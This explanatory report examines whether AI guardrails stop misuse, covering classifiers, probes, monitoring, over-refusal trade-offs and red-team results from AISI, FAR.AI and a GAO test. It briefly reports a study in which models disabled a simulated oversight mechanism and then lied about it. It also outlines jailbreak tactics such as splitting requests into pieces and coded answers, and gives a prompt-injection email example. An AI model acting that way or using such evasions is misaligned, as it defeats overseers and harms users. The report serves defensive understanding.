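# Are the guardrails in AI models enough to stop misuse, and should present harms or catastrophic risks come first?

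## What are guardrails, misuse and catastrophic risk?

Guardrails are protections that developers build into artificial intelligence (AI) models, or into the services around them, to stop people from using the models to do harm. Almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI systems such as OpenAI's ChatGPT for work and study, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence survey that over 100 experts helped to write. The abilities that make these systems useful also help people who mean harm. A system that writes software can help to write malware, and one that summarises scientific papers can help someone plan an attack.

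People disagree about whether guardrails work well enough to control such misuse. They also disagree about whether governments and developers should deal first with the harm AI already does or with catastrophic risk, which is the possibility that misuse of AI systems, or people losing control of them, leads to mass death or a lasting collapse of institutions.

### How a model reaches its users

A chat model starts as a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network over weeks or months, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. This gives the network broad knowledge but no settled way of answering a request. In post-training, people write sample answers and rate the network's own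 attempts, and further training favours the kind of answer they rated highly. The developer then adds other software, such as a chat window, web search and filters, and offers the finished product through a website or an interface that other companies' programs can call. Bengio and colleagues call the network a "model" and the finished product a "system". GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with web access and content processing.

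An AI agent is a model with tools, such as a browser, a memory and control of a computer, plus software that lets it plan a step, carry it out and use the result to plan the next. An agent can send an email or run code itself, while a chatbot's bad answer has no effect until a person acts on it, so both misuse and accidents are more dangerous with agents.

A developer can place protections at almost every stage of this process. It can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to decline certain requests, screen inputs and outputs, and close suspicious accounts. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write an email that poses as a neighbour's bank and asks the neighbour to confirm her password. A chatbot with working guardrails declines, and may offer to explain how to recognise such emails. If the same user asks for a sample phishing email for a staff training course, the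 right answer is much less clear, because the text would be nearly the same and the chatbot has little evidence of the user's purpose beyond what the user types.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its guardrails are meant to withhold. Some jailbreaks work for only a single request, while a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a category. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines a universal jailbreak more strictly, as a procedure that is automatic or trivial for a person to carry out and that turns any question into an input the model responds to as it would without restrictions. Once someone finds a universal jailbreak, anyone with a copy can use it until the developer closes the gap, without having to find a new jailbreak for each request.

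All of this assumes that the developer runs the model. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and alter them. The developer then has no account to close, and a filter operates only if the person running the model installs one. Users can also retrain the model until it stops refusing. Bengio and colleagues credit open-weight models with large benefits for research and commerce, especially for people with few resources, but point out that a developer cannot recall the weights after release.

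### Three sources of harm

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of AI by how the harm comes about. Misuse is deliberate: a person uses an AI system to cause harm. A malfunction is a failure of the system itself, and the category runs from fabricated facts and faulty code to loss of control, where AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. Systemic risks come from widespread use across society and the economy, even where every user means well and every system works as designed. The examples here are disruption of the labour market and the weakening of critical thinking in people who rely on AI tools. (The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in another sense, for large-scale harm from general-purpose models.)

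The three categories overlap, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. They also leave out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition discussed, because the 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capability. A comparison of present and future harms based on this classification will therefore omit several present ones.

Public argument tends to use a different division, between "near-term" and "catastrophic" risks. This is a muddle, since one term is a date and the other is a size. Each of the three sources can produce harm at either end of the scale:

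| Source of harm | Small or local | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A fraudster clones a voice and persuades a parent to send money | A group releases a pandemic agent that it developed with AI help |
| Malfunction | An agent ignores an instruction to stop and deletes a user's files | AI systems act against human intentions and nobody can regain control |
| Systemic effects | Employers hire fewer junior writers | Institutions leave so many decisions to AI that people no longer govern them |

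Misuse of AI ranges from everyday fraud to the development of biological weapons. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, treats fraud as a present problem. Its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) cites an academic estimate that generative AI could cut the cost of phishing, the use of deceptive messages to extract passwords and similar information, by more than 95 percent. The harm from AI-assisted biological weapons is hypothetical and potentially catastrophic, but developers are already making decisions about it. In 2025 several of them added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons.

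Loss of control is harder to classify, partly because people use the phrase for different things. Bengio and colleagues reserve it for scenarios in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and they treat the unintended behaviour of existing systems as a separate problem of reliability. But such behaviour varies in severity. In one laboratory study they describe, researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs"; some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and later made false statements about it. This harmed no one, but an agent that did the same on a company's network might disrupt the company's work for a week. Experts disagree about how severe the consequences could become. Some find even human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the dangerous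 behaviour in time.

Bengio and colleagues also distinguish a passive form of loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they lose control without any AI system defying them. This outcome belongs with the systemic effects in the table, and it is a reason to doubt that AI's social consequences are always the lesser worry.

### Misuse and prompt injection

In misuse the user intends harm, whereas in prompt injection a third party hides instructions in something the model reads for an innocent user, such as a web page, a document or an email. For example, a woman might ask an AI assistant to summarise her inbox when one of the messages tells the assistant to forward her other mail to a stranger. If the assistant complies, the stranger can read her mail.

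Official descriptions often treat misuse and prompt injection as one problem. GAO's category of malicious use includes any case in which "attackers or other users" cause a system to produce harmful content, disclose sensitive information or carry out instructions that defy its purpose. The two problems need different defences, although grouping them is reasonable in a short public briefing. A guardrail against misuse has to recognise a harmful request. A request to forward mail is ordinary, and the harm in this case comes from who made it. A defence against injection has to keep the user's instructions separate from text that the model merely reads, and it helps to limit what an agent can do without the user's approval. A model could therefore refuse every harmful request from its users and still be vulnerable to injection.

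The risk grows with the tools an agent can use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls it agent hijacking and has developed tests for it. More generally, GAO reports that NIST and others have concluded that nobody can fully secure an AI system.

### From intent to harm

A successful jailbreak leads to harm only if several other things happen. Someone has to try to cause harm and get past the guardrails, whether with a jailbreak or with a request that looks innocent. The help they receive then has to matter. Uplift is the usual word for how much more a person can do with an AI model than with the other means available, such as a search engine, a textbook or a skilled accomplice. An answer that repeats the first page of search results gives no uplift, however alarming it looks. The person must then carry out the act, which may require money, materials, practical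 skill or weeks of patience, without being stopped by the police, the bank that reviews the transfer or anyone else.

The expected harm in a year is the number of attempts, multiplied by the probability of each later step and by the damage:

$$H = N \times p_{\text{past}} \times p_{\text{help}} \times p_{\text{act}} \times p_{\text{unstopped}} \times D$$

$N$ is the number of attempts per year and $D$ is the average damage from a successful attempt. Each $p$ is the probability of one step, given that the earlier steps have happened: getting past the guardrails, receiving help that matters, carrying out the act, and not being stopped.

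Invented numbers can illustrate expected harm. Suppose criminals attempt a type of fraud 100,000 times a year. One attempt in ten gets past the guardrails, half of those get useful help, one in five of those leads to a fraud, and half of the frauds succeed. That makes 500 successful frauds a year, and at \$1,000 each the expected harm is \$500,000 a year. Suppose also that two groups a year try to start a pandemic, with the same chances of getting past the guardrails and getting useful help. One in a hundred of those with useful help produces the agent, half of those are not stopped, and a pandemic does \$1 trillion in damage. An attempt succeeds once in 2,000 years on average, but the expected harm is \$500 million a year, a thousand times that of the fraud.

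If the developer now improves the guardrails so that one attempt in a hundred gets past them, both figures fall tenfold. The pandemic still accounts for \$50 million a year, a hundred times what the fraud cost before the improvement. So a failure rate that is tolerable for one kind of misuse can be far too high for another. (Whether a rare catastrophe and a steady trickle of losses are really comparable in this way is part of the dispute over priority.)

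Guardrails act mainly on $p_{\text{past}}$. They also have some effect on the other terms, since the threat of a police report may deter people from trying, and a model that never learned the dangerous material is of little use even after a jailbreak. But those terms depend largely on the world outside the model. Bengio and colleagues list measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling vaccines, and adding login checks that make stolen passwords less useful. In the invented pandemic case, screening that cut the share of unstopped attempts from one in two to one in twenty would reduce expected harm as much as the tenfold better guardrails.

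The terms are not independent, and AI can change several of them at once. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modeled nine kinds of cyberattack using four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success and the damage per attack. They distinguish efficacy uplift (an attack is more likely to work), volume uplift (attackers launch more attacks) and target uplift (attackers can take on richer or better-defended victims). Using estimates from human experts and from language models simulating experts, they found that the AI of the time raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, with no single factor behind the increase. They advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. Still, the result is a reason not to treat $N$ and $D$ as fixed while only the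 guardrails vary.

Clymer and colleagues, who include researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, take a narrower case and work it out more fully. They consider novices with less than \$30,000 who spend at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. If $a$ is the expected number of such attempts, $f_T(t)$ the distribution of the time $t$ that people are willing to invest, and $p(t)$ the probability of success after that much time, the risk is

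$$R = aD \int_0^\infty p(t)\, f_T(t)\, dt$$

They calculate this once for a world without the AI assistant and once for a world with the assistant and its guardrails. The difference is the assistant's uplift. The subtraction matters because some people would have succeeded without the assistant, and no guardrails on it could stop them.

In this model, guardrails work by slowing people down. Someone who is willing to spend three months on a project but loses two of them to finding jailbreaks and replacing banned accounts gets only as far as an unobstructed user would in one month. Many people will give up sooner. Whether evading the guardrails takes more time than the AI's help saves is therefore a more useful test than whether a jailbreak exists.

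The same approach can show what happens when the guardrails fail completely. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example parameters, the risk took three months to rise above the acceptable threshold, because novices need time to turn answers into a working plan. A developer who could repair the guardrails or restrict access within one month would therefore act before the risk crossed that threshold. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, so the three-month figure cannot be applied to any real product.

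The model shows that whether guardrails are "sufficient" depends heavily on facts that testing them cannot supply. Murray and colleagues make a similar criticism of developers' common practice of testing whether an AI model has a dangerous ability and adding protections if it does. They argue that this practice doesn't measure the risk itself, so it cannot show how much the protections reduce that risk or whether they are enough. The reasoning about time also fails for harms that need only a few requests, as Clymer and colleagues concede. A scam email, for example, takes one answer, and the developer may learn of the jailbreak only after the victim has paid.

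## How do the guardrails work?

Developers combine several guardrails in a hosted AI service because each one misses some attacks. This approach, called defence in depth, means an attacker has to defeat every guardrail.

A user might give a model the source code of hospital software and ask it to find a security flaw. If the model finds one, the user might then ask for an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. A security tester working for the hospital needs an exploit to prove that the flaw is real, but a criminal who plans to extort the hospital would make the same request. The request is dual use, meaning that the same help serves both legitimate and harmful ends.

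### Removing dangerous material from the training data

Developers apply the earliest guardrail months before anyone uses the model. They filter the training data to remove documents that teach something dangerous, such as laboratory methods for working with a pathogen, so the model can't learn from them. The filtering is based only on the documents themselves. It works best when the dangerous knowledge is confined to a small specialist literature that few other tasks need.

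It does almost nothing about the exploit. Finding and using software flaws draws on the same knowledge of programming that makes the model worth paying for, and no developer could delete that and still have a product. Filters also miss documents, and a model with web search can look up what its training left out. (Filtering matters more for open-weight models, where most of the other protections are missing.)

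### Refusal training

Refusal training happens during post-training. The developer trains the model to decline harmful requests, mixing in harmless ones so that it doesn't learn to decline everything. The trained model decides based on the conversation so far, and its decision is the answer it writes. Early refusal training taught models to either refuse or comply fully. Both are bad responses to the exploit request, because refusing fails the tester and complying fully helps the criminal.

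Developers have since added two refinements. The first trains the model to recall the developer's written policy and reason about how it applies before answering. The second, called safe-completion training, scores the answer on whether it is safe and useful rather than on whether the model refused. A model trained this way might explain the flaw and how to repair it but leave out the exploit. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claims that GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, responds more safely to unsafe requests than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones.

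A user can still claim to have the hospital's permission, and the model can't check. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts such claims somewhat more readily than the company's Opus 5 model. Jailbreaks are the other weakness. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 59 percent, but Astra still didn't refuse about one request in twelve. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) turn to monitoring because they conclude that current training methods are not robust enough to rely on alone.

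### Classifiers trained from written rules

A classifier is a separate model that labels text as harmful or harmless and can block the harmful text. It isn't trained to please users, and the developer can replace it without retraining the main model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented example, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, designed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

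The team began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the system should permit, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and what it should restrict, such as acquiring restricted chemicals. A version of the model without refusal training then wrote questions in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software translated and paraphrased these examples and inserted them into known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers would learn to recognise the content in different forms. Another model generated further attacks. Finally, the team added ordinary harmless text from contractors to teach the classifiers what to let through. When a new danger appears, the developer can edit the list and generate new training data without waiting for real examples of misuse.

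The 2025 system used two classifiers, one to check the user's input and one to check the output as the model produced it. After every token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate crossed a threshold, the system stopped the answer. Users could read the answer as it was produced, without waiting for a check of the whole text, but the system couldn't retract what it had already shown.

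To test a prototype, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding faults, and offered up to \$15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They estimate that 183 people actively took part and that the group spent about 4,720 hours on it, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One attempt seemed to succeed, but it exploited a bug that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier raised a flag. Testing continued in public in February 2025, and Anthropic has since said that its bug bounty against this generation turned up one universal jailbreak.

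The prototype achieved this robustness but refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impractical. Sharma and colleagues therefore built another version, focused on chemical weapons, with a longer list of permitted content, new thresholds and a smaller underlying model. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points (19 conversations), and it added 23.7 percent to computing costs. It blocked 95 percent of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 percent for refusal training alone. However, people spent their thousands of hours attacking the prototype, so the figures for robustness under human attack and for practicality describe different systems.

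The programmer Simon Willison (2025) objected to the target, arguing that a jailbreak that extracts answers to only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. But for weapons, Sharma and colleagues argue, a novice needs reliable help with nearly every step of a long process. Their most successful participant obtained detailed answers to six questions in ten. If a project had ten steps, each needing a detailed answer, and the chance of getting one were 60 percent at each step, the whole project would succeed with probability $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6 percent. They call their own (slightly more generous) version of this calculation illustrative, since real steps are neither independent nor equally hard. Willison's objection still holds in the hospital case, because an exploit may take only one good answer.

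### Judging the whole exchange

The 2025 design had a structural weakness because neither classifier checked the question and answer together. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could scatter a request in harmless-looking pieces through a long input, or have the model answer in a code that only makes sense alongside the question. These disguises also made the model less capable. On a test of graduate-level science, two such attacks cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2 percent to 32.3 and 49 percent. But the gap between those two results suggests that a better disguise could preserve more of the model's ability.

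Anthropic's answer was an "exchange classifier", which checks the output alongside the input that produced it. A reply about food flavourings looks innocent unless it is read with the message that made "flavouring" a code word. This classifier needed about 50 percent more computing than the older pair, so the team added a smaller one that checks everything first and passes anything suspicious, about a tenth of traffic, to the larger one, which makes the decision. The small classifier can be oversensitive because its false alarms use some extra computing but don't cause refusals. Together with a newer underlying model and other savings, this arrangement cut the computing needed for the exchange classifier by a factor of 5.4. It held up in the bug bounty, but experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

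### Probes that read the model's internal activity

Even a small classifier has to process all the text again. A probe avoids this by reusing the main model's activations, the long lists of numbers that the model computes at each token to represent the text so far. The probe is a small formula, trained on labelled examples, that turns those numbers into a score for harm. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, for an open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe on all layers needs about 377,000 operations per token. Even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many.

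The difficulty is how to combine the scores of many tokens into one verdict. The simplest probe takes an average. If $x_j$ is the list of activations for token $j$, $w$ the weights that the probe has learned and $n$ the length of the input, the score is

$$s_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

A probe that averages its scores over a whole input can miss a short harmful request. If a user buries a 100-token request for an exploit in 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, the request makes up only one part in 9,000 of the average. Kramár and colleagues, who built probes for Google's Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, found that an averaging probe missed 99 percent of attacks in very long inputs. A probe that used the highest score anywhere in the text missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82 percent of the harmless long inputs, because a long input has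 many chances to produce one high score. The team selected a design that takes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest. It missed 3 percent of the long attacks and flagged 1.2 percent of the harmless long inputs.

It did much worse against attacks that another model had rewritten as part of a story, missing 42 percent of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that costs far more to run for the same job, missed 21 percent. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Anthropic is more optimistic, and argues that an attacker will find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activity than its final output. The Gemini probes monitored only inputs, and only for cyberattacks, so the two positions don't directly contradict each other. Still, the measured result is a reason not to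 treat Anthropic's claim as settled.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

The final system in Cunningham and colleagues' paper puts a probe in the position of the small classifier. The probe scores every exchange while the model is writing. It sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to an exchange classifier, and the system then combines both scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

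The labels used to train the probe describe whole exchanges, but a harmful exchange often opens with harmless sentences, and a probe that learned to flag those openings would also flag innocent conversations. The team therefore smoothed the scores over 16 tokens at a time and, in training, gave most weight to the places where the probe's scores for harm were highest.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on this system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which the paper defines as an attack that gets more than five of eight forbidden questions answered with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. They found no universal jailbreak. The team also ran the system for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a "shadow deployment", where it scores conversations without affecting them, and it would have refused 0.05 percent of queries. Anthropic puts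 the added computing cost at roughly 1 percent on traffic to Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues compare the four designs:

| Design | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
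| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The saving in cost is enormous and easy to believe, but the refusal and robustness columns deserve more caution. Anthropic advertises an 87 percent drop in refusals, from 0.38 percent in the 2025 paper to 0.05 percent. But when the team rebuilt the older design for this comparison, its refusal rate was only 0.073 percent, so the like-for-like drop is about a third. Two of the intermediate designs also refused less than the final one. The robustness figures are based on very few vulnerabilities. At the older pair's rate, we would expect 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and if the attempts were independent, there would still be about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. The questions and the bounty rules also changed between rounds. Still, the new system is probably at least as robust as the old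 one.

### Monitoring accounts

The guardrails described so far judge one conversation at a time. A careful criminal could ask about the flaw on Monday, about the hospital's network on Wednesday and about hiding the traces a week later, and each conversation might look harmless on its own. Companies monitor accounts to find such patterns. OpenAI describes "offline detection", which works after the model has answered, and says that Astra's safeguards handle context across conversations better than before. ITPro reports that OpenAI uses both automatic and human review to enforce its rules. For the Mythos class of models, Anthropic now keeps all traffic for 30 days, including that of business customers, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests.

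The developer can warn, restrict or close an account. OpenAI also has a milder option for accounts that it assesses as higher risk, which is to have Astra refuse a wider range of their requests. The same question about the hospital's software may therefore get a fuller answer on one account than on another. Monitoring often leads to action only after the user has the answer, which is too late to stop a single exploit. A banned user can also open another account, or divide the work among several services so that no one company sees the whole pattern.

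### Restricted access for vetted users

Vetting helps establish who the user is, which no analysis of the text can do. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which has stricter safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos relaxes some of them for people and organisations that Anthropic has checked. Fable lets every user search source code for vulnerabilities, so it would answer the first half of the hospital request. Its classifiers aim to block tasks like the exploit, so a tester who needs one has to apply for Mythos. OpenAI has a similar plan for Astra. A small group of testers gets the advanced cybersecurity features first, and a programme called Daybreak Blue then extends them to more defenders.

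Vetting can fail to prevent misuse while also delaying access for honest users. An approved employee may turn dishonest, or a thief may steal their password and gain access to the model with fewer safeguards. Many honest people are still waiting for access. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had no clear timeline for a standard application process, and in September Anthropic still described its cyber verification route to Mythos 5.1 as coming "in the near future". A freelance tester for a rural hospital will probably be among the last to get access, though the hospital may need the help more than a bank does.

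### Do the layers multiply?

Suppose a service has three protections and each misses 10 percent of attacks. The usual reasoning multiplies the three figures and arrives at 0.1 percent, one attack in a thousand. That holds only if the failures are independent. In general the share that gets through is

$$P = p_1 \times p_{2|1} \times p_{3|1,2}$$

where $p_1$ is the share of attacks that the first protection misses, $p_{2|1}$ is the share of those that the second also misses, and $p_{3|1,2}$ is the share of what remains that the third misses too. If the same attacks defeat all three, the last two terms equal 1 and 10 percent get through, a hundred times as many as the optimistic figure.

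Real layers fall somewhere in between. Sharma and colleagues tested different combinations of layers on a sample of prompts from their bug bounty. An unprotected model gave harmful answers to about 16 percent of them. (The figure is low probably because participants had changed the questions so much to get past the classifiers.) Refusal training reduced the rate to 14 percent, adding an input classifier reduced it to 2 percent, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5 percent. So the output classifier missed a quarter of the attacks that had got past the earlier layers.

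It is hard to make protections fail independently when they are trained on the same data, as Anthropic's classifiers are. Cunningham and colleagues found that two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other more than their probe's scores agreed with an external classifier's. Combining the probe with a classifier also worked better than combining two classifiers. This is good evidence for mixing different kinds of protection, but it doesn't justify simply multiplying the layers' failure rates, because attackers keep searching for inputs on which all the layers fail rather than choosing inputs at random.

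### False alarms and over-refusal

Malicious requests are rare, so most of the conversations that even an excellent filter flags are harmless. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations, of which 100 are malicious, and a filter catches 90 percent of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.05 percent of the others. It would flag 90 malicious conversations and about 50,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 557 would be correct. If the developer closed accounts after a single flag, almost everyone it banned would be innocent. If a human reviewer spent five minutes on each flag, the work would take over 4,000 hours.

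Over-refusal is the blocking of harmless requests, and the developer decides how much of it to accept. A classifier or probe produces a score, and the developer chooses the score at which the system acts. Suppose a lower threshold in the same example catches 99 of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of everyone else. It stops nine more attacks than the original threshold but adds 450,000 false alarms. If each false alarm costs a user one dollar's worth of annoyance and lost time, the original threshold costs about \$556 for each attack it stops, while stopping each of the nine extra attacks costs \$50,000.

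Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the attack. With the invented figures from the section above, a fraud attempt that gets past the guardrails does \$50 of damage on average, and an attempt to start a pandemic does \$2.5 billion. Either threshold would easily be worth using against the pandemic, but not against the fraud. A single threshold for all kinds of harm would therefore be a mistake.

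Developers vary a good deal in how they weigh false alarms against missed attacks. Kramár and colleagues gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack, but gave a false alarm on a harmless cybersecurity question less than half the weight of a missed attack. Sharma and colleagues fixed limits on false alarms, such as an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points on one collection of multi-turn conversations, and then caught as many jailbreaks as those limits allowed. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately erred on the side of caution, and its classifiers intervened in somewhat under 5 percent of sessions. The classifiers passed the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, instead of leaving the user with a refusal, which made each false alarm less disruptive and a low threshold easier to defend.

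An average can also hide over-refusal in particular subjects. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7 percent of short everyday requests but 6.7 percent of harmless questions about cybersecurity. Sharma and colleagues likewise saw a more noticeable increase in false alarms on questions about chemistry. The hospital's security tester and the chemistry student are therefore more likely than most users to be wrongly flagged.

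Testing a model on both harmful and harmless requests helps show whether it looks safe only because it refuses too much. *Fortress*, a benchmark from Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models, pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one on a similar topic. Among the older models on its list, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a low risk score of 13 out of 100 but refused 21 percent of the harmless prompts, whereas DeepSeek R1 refused 0.5 percent and had a risk score of 74. Changing the threshold for refusal reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while better training can reduce both. Claude 4 Opus had a risk score of 25 and refused 1.9 percent of the harmless prompts, both lower than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 38 and 4.5 percent.

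## How well do the guardrails hold when experts attack them?

Most of the test results so far come from the companies that built the guardrails. Outsiders also test them through red-teaming, which means making authorised attempts to defeat a system's protections to find their weaknesses. A British government institute broke every system it tested, while an American nonprofit tried 1,500 attacks on each of two leading models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, and found no universal jailbreak for either. Both results are credible because the two teams used different attack methods and defined success differently.

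### How much work an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied more than 30 advanced AI systems since late 2023. Its specialists work with the developers, posing as attackers and trying to extract answers that a developer's policies forbid. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says the specialists found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no guardrails.

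AISI found that guardrails against biological misuse were harder to break in the newer of two leading systems released six months apart. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. AISI credits the improvement to extra layers of protection, such as Anthropic's classifiers, and to developers finding and fixing jailbreaks faster.

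The fortyfold figure comes from comparing two unnamed systems in one of the best-defended subjects, so it is weak evidence of how fast guardrails in general are improving. Seven hours is only about one working day for one specialist. AISI expects a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack, which is reassuring as long as no expert shares a finished jailbreak with novices.

AISI found much less progress elsewhere. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find worked on some very recent systems. Requests outside biology were often much easier to get through, even on the same model, and some systems answered certain forbidden requests without any jailbreak. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack, and the developer's effort mattered most. Using data from a public competition, AISI found that models' scores on a hard science test accounted for only about 10 percent of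 the variation in their resistance to attack ($R^2 = 0.097$).

Bengio and colleagues similarly concluded in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that harmful output has become harder to obtain, but that users can still sometimes get it.

### The same attacks on every model

The time experts take to break a model's guardrails is hard to compare across companies, because one expert may be more skilled or luckier than another. So FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, ran the same attacks on every model. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined into more than 100 million possible attacks. The team drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand.

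The team tested the attacks on requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half of the requests were technical questions that outside experts had reviewed, and half were plainly harmful. To avoid the expense of running every attack on every request, the team screened the attacks in stages. An attack first had to succeed on four of eight requests in a domain, and then on half of 24 new ones. The team ran the attacks that passed both stages on all 72 requests in that domain. An attack that succeeded on at least 54 of them, or three-quarters, counted as a universal jailbreak.

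The team tested the models in June and July 2026:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 hand-built attacks | Total | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | \$58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | \$278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | over \$14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | over \$14,000 |

Expertise made a large difference where the guardrails were weak. More than three-quarters of the hand-built attacks worked on Grok 4.5 in at least one domain, compared with about 6 percent of the random ones. But both kinds of attack worked best on the same models in the same domains, so the red-teamer seems to have exploited known weaknesses more efficiently without finding new ones. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, also withstood every attack.

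FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of a cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 even lower, at \$24. These prices assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. The \$14,000 is a statistical lower bound. If the collection contains a universal jailbreak at all, an attacker searching it at random would probably have to spend at least that much to find one.

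One may well exist. If a share $p$ of all the possible attacks were universal jailbreaks, the chance of missing every one of them in 1,000 random draws would be

$$(1-p)^{1000}$$

This falls to 5 percent when $p$ is about 0.003, so the random search alone can't rule out that 0.3 percent of the 100 million combinations work, which would be 300,000 jailbreaks. The failure of all 500 hand-built attacks makes so large a number less likely, but an attacker needs only one working combination.

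Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adjust to the model's responses, because they cost too much to run on this scale. These attacks are often the most effective against strong guardrails, so FAR.AI presents its test as a minimum, and a model that passes may still be insecure. Under FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, developers should make sure that no known or easily discovered version of the listed attacks reliably produces usable help in the five domains. A model that fails lacks protections that competitors already use.

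Some models fall far short of this minimum. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that attackers with little skill succeeded against DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98 to 100 percent of the time in every domain tested. One public jailbreak for the model's predecessor still worked on it without changes.

### A covert government test

In spring 2026, investigators from GAO, the US audit office, tested the four most widely used chatbots (Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok) as a customer might, without telling the companies. They randomly assigned two to plan a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and two to plan an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic damage. GAO released its report, GAO-27-108814, on 18 November, but didn't disclose the prompts or which chatbot produced which plan.

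All four chatbots refused at first. The investigators got past the guardrails and obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours of testing, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). They assembled attack plans from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience, then checked what they safely could. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that outside experts confirmed the explosives would detonate and the grid attack would have an effect.

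GAO called the plans "largely viable", which is weaker than a finding that an attack would succeed. International Business Times UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) mentions inaccurate maps, overlooked physical barriers and a proposed date that didn't match a scheduled event.

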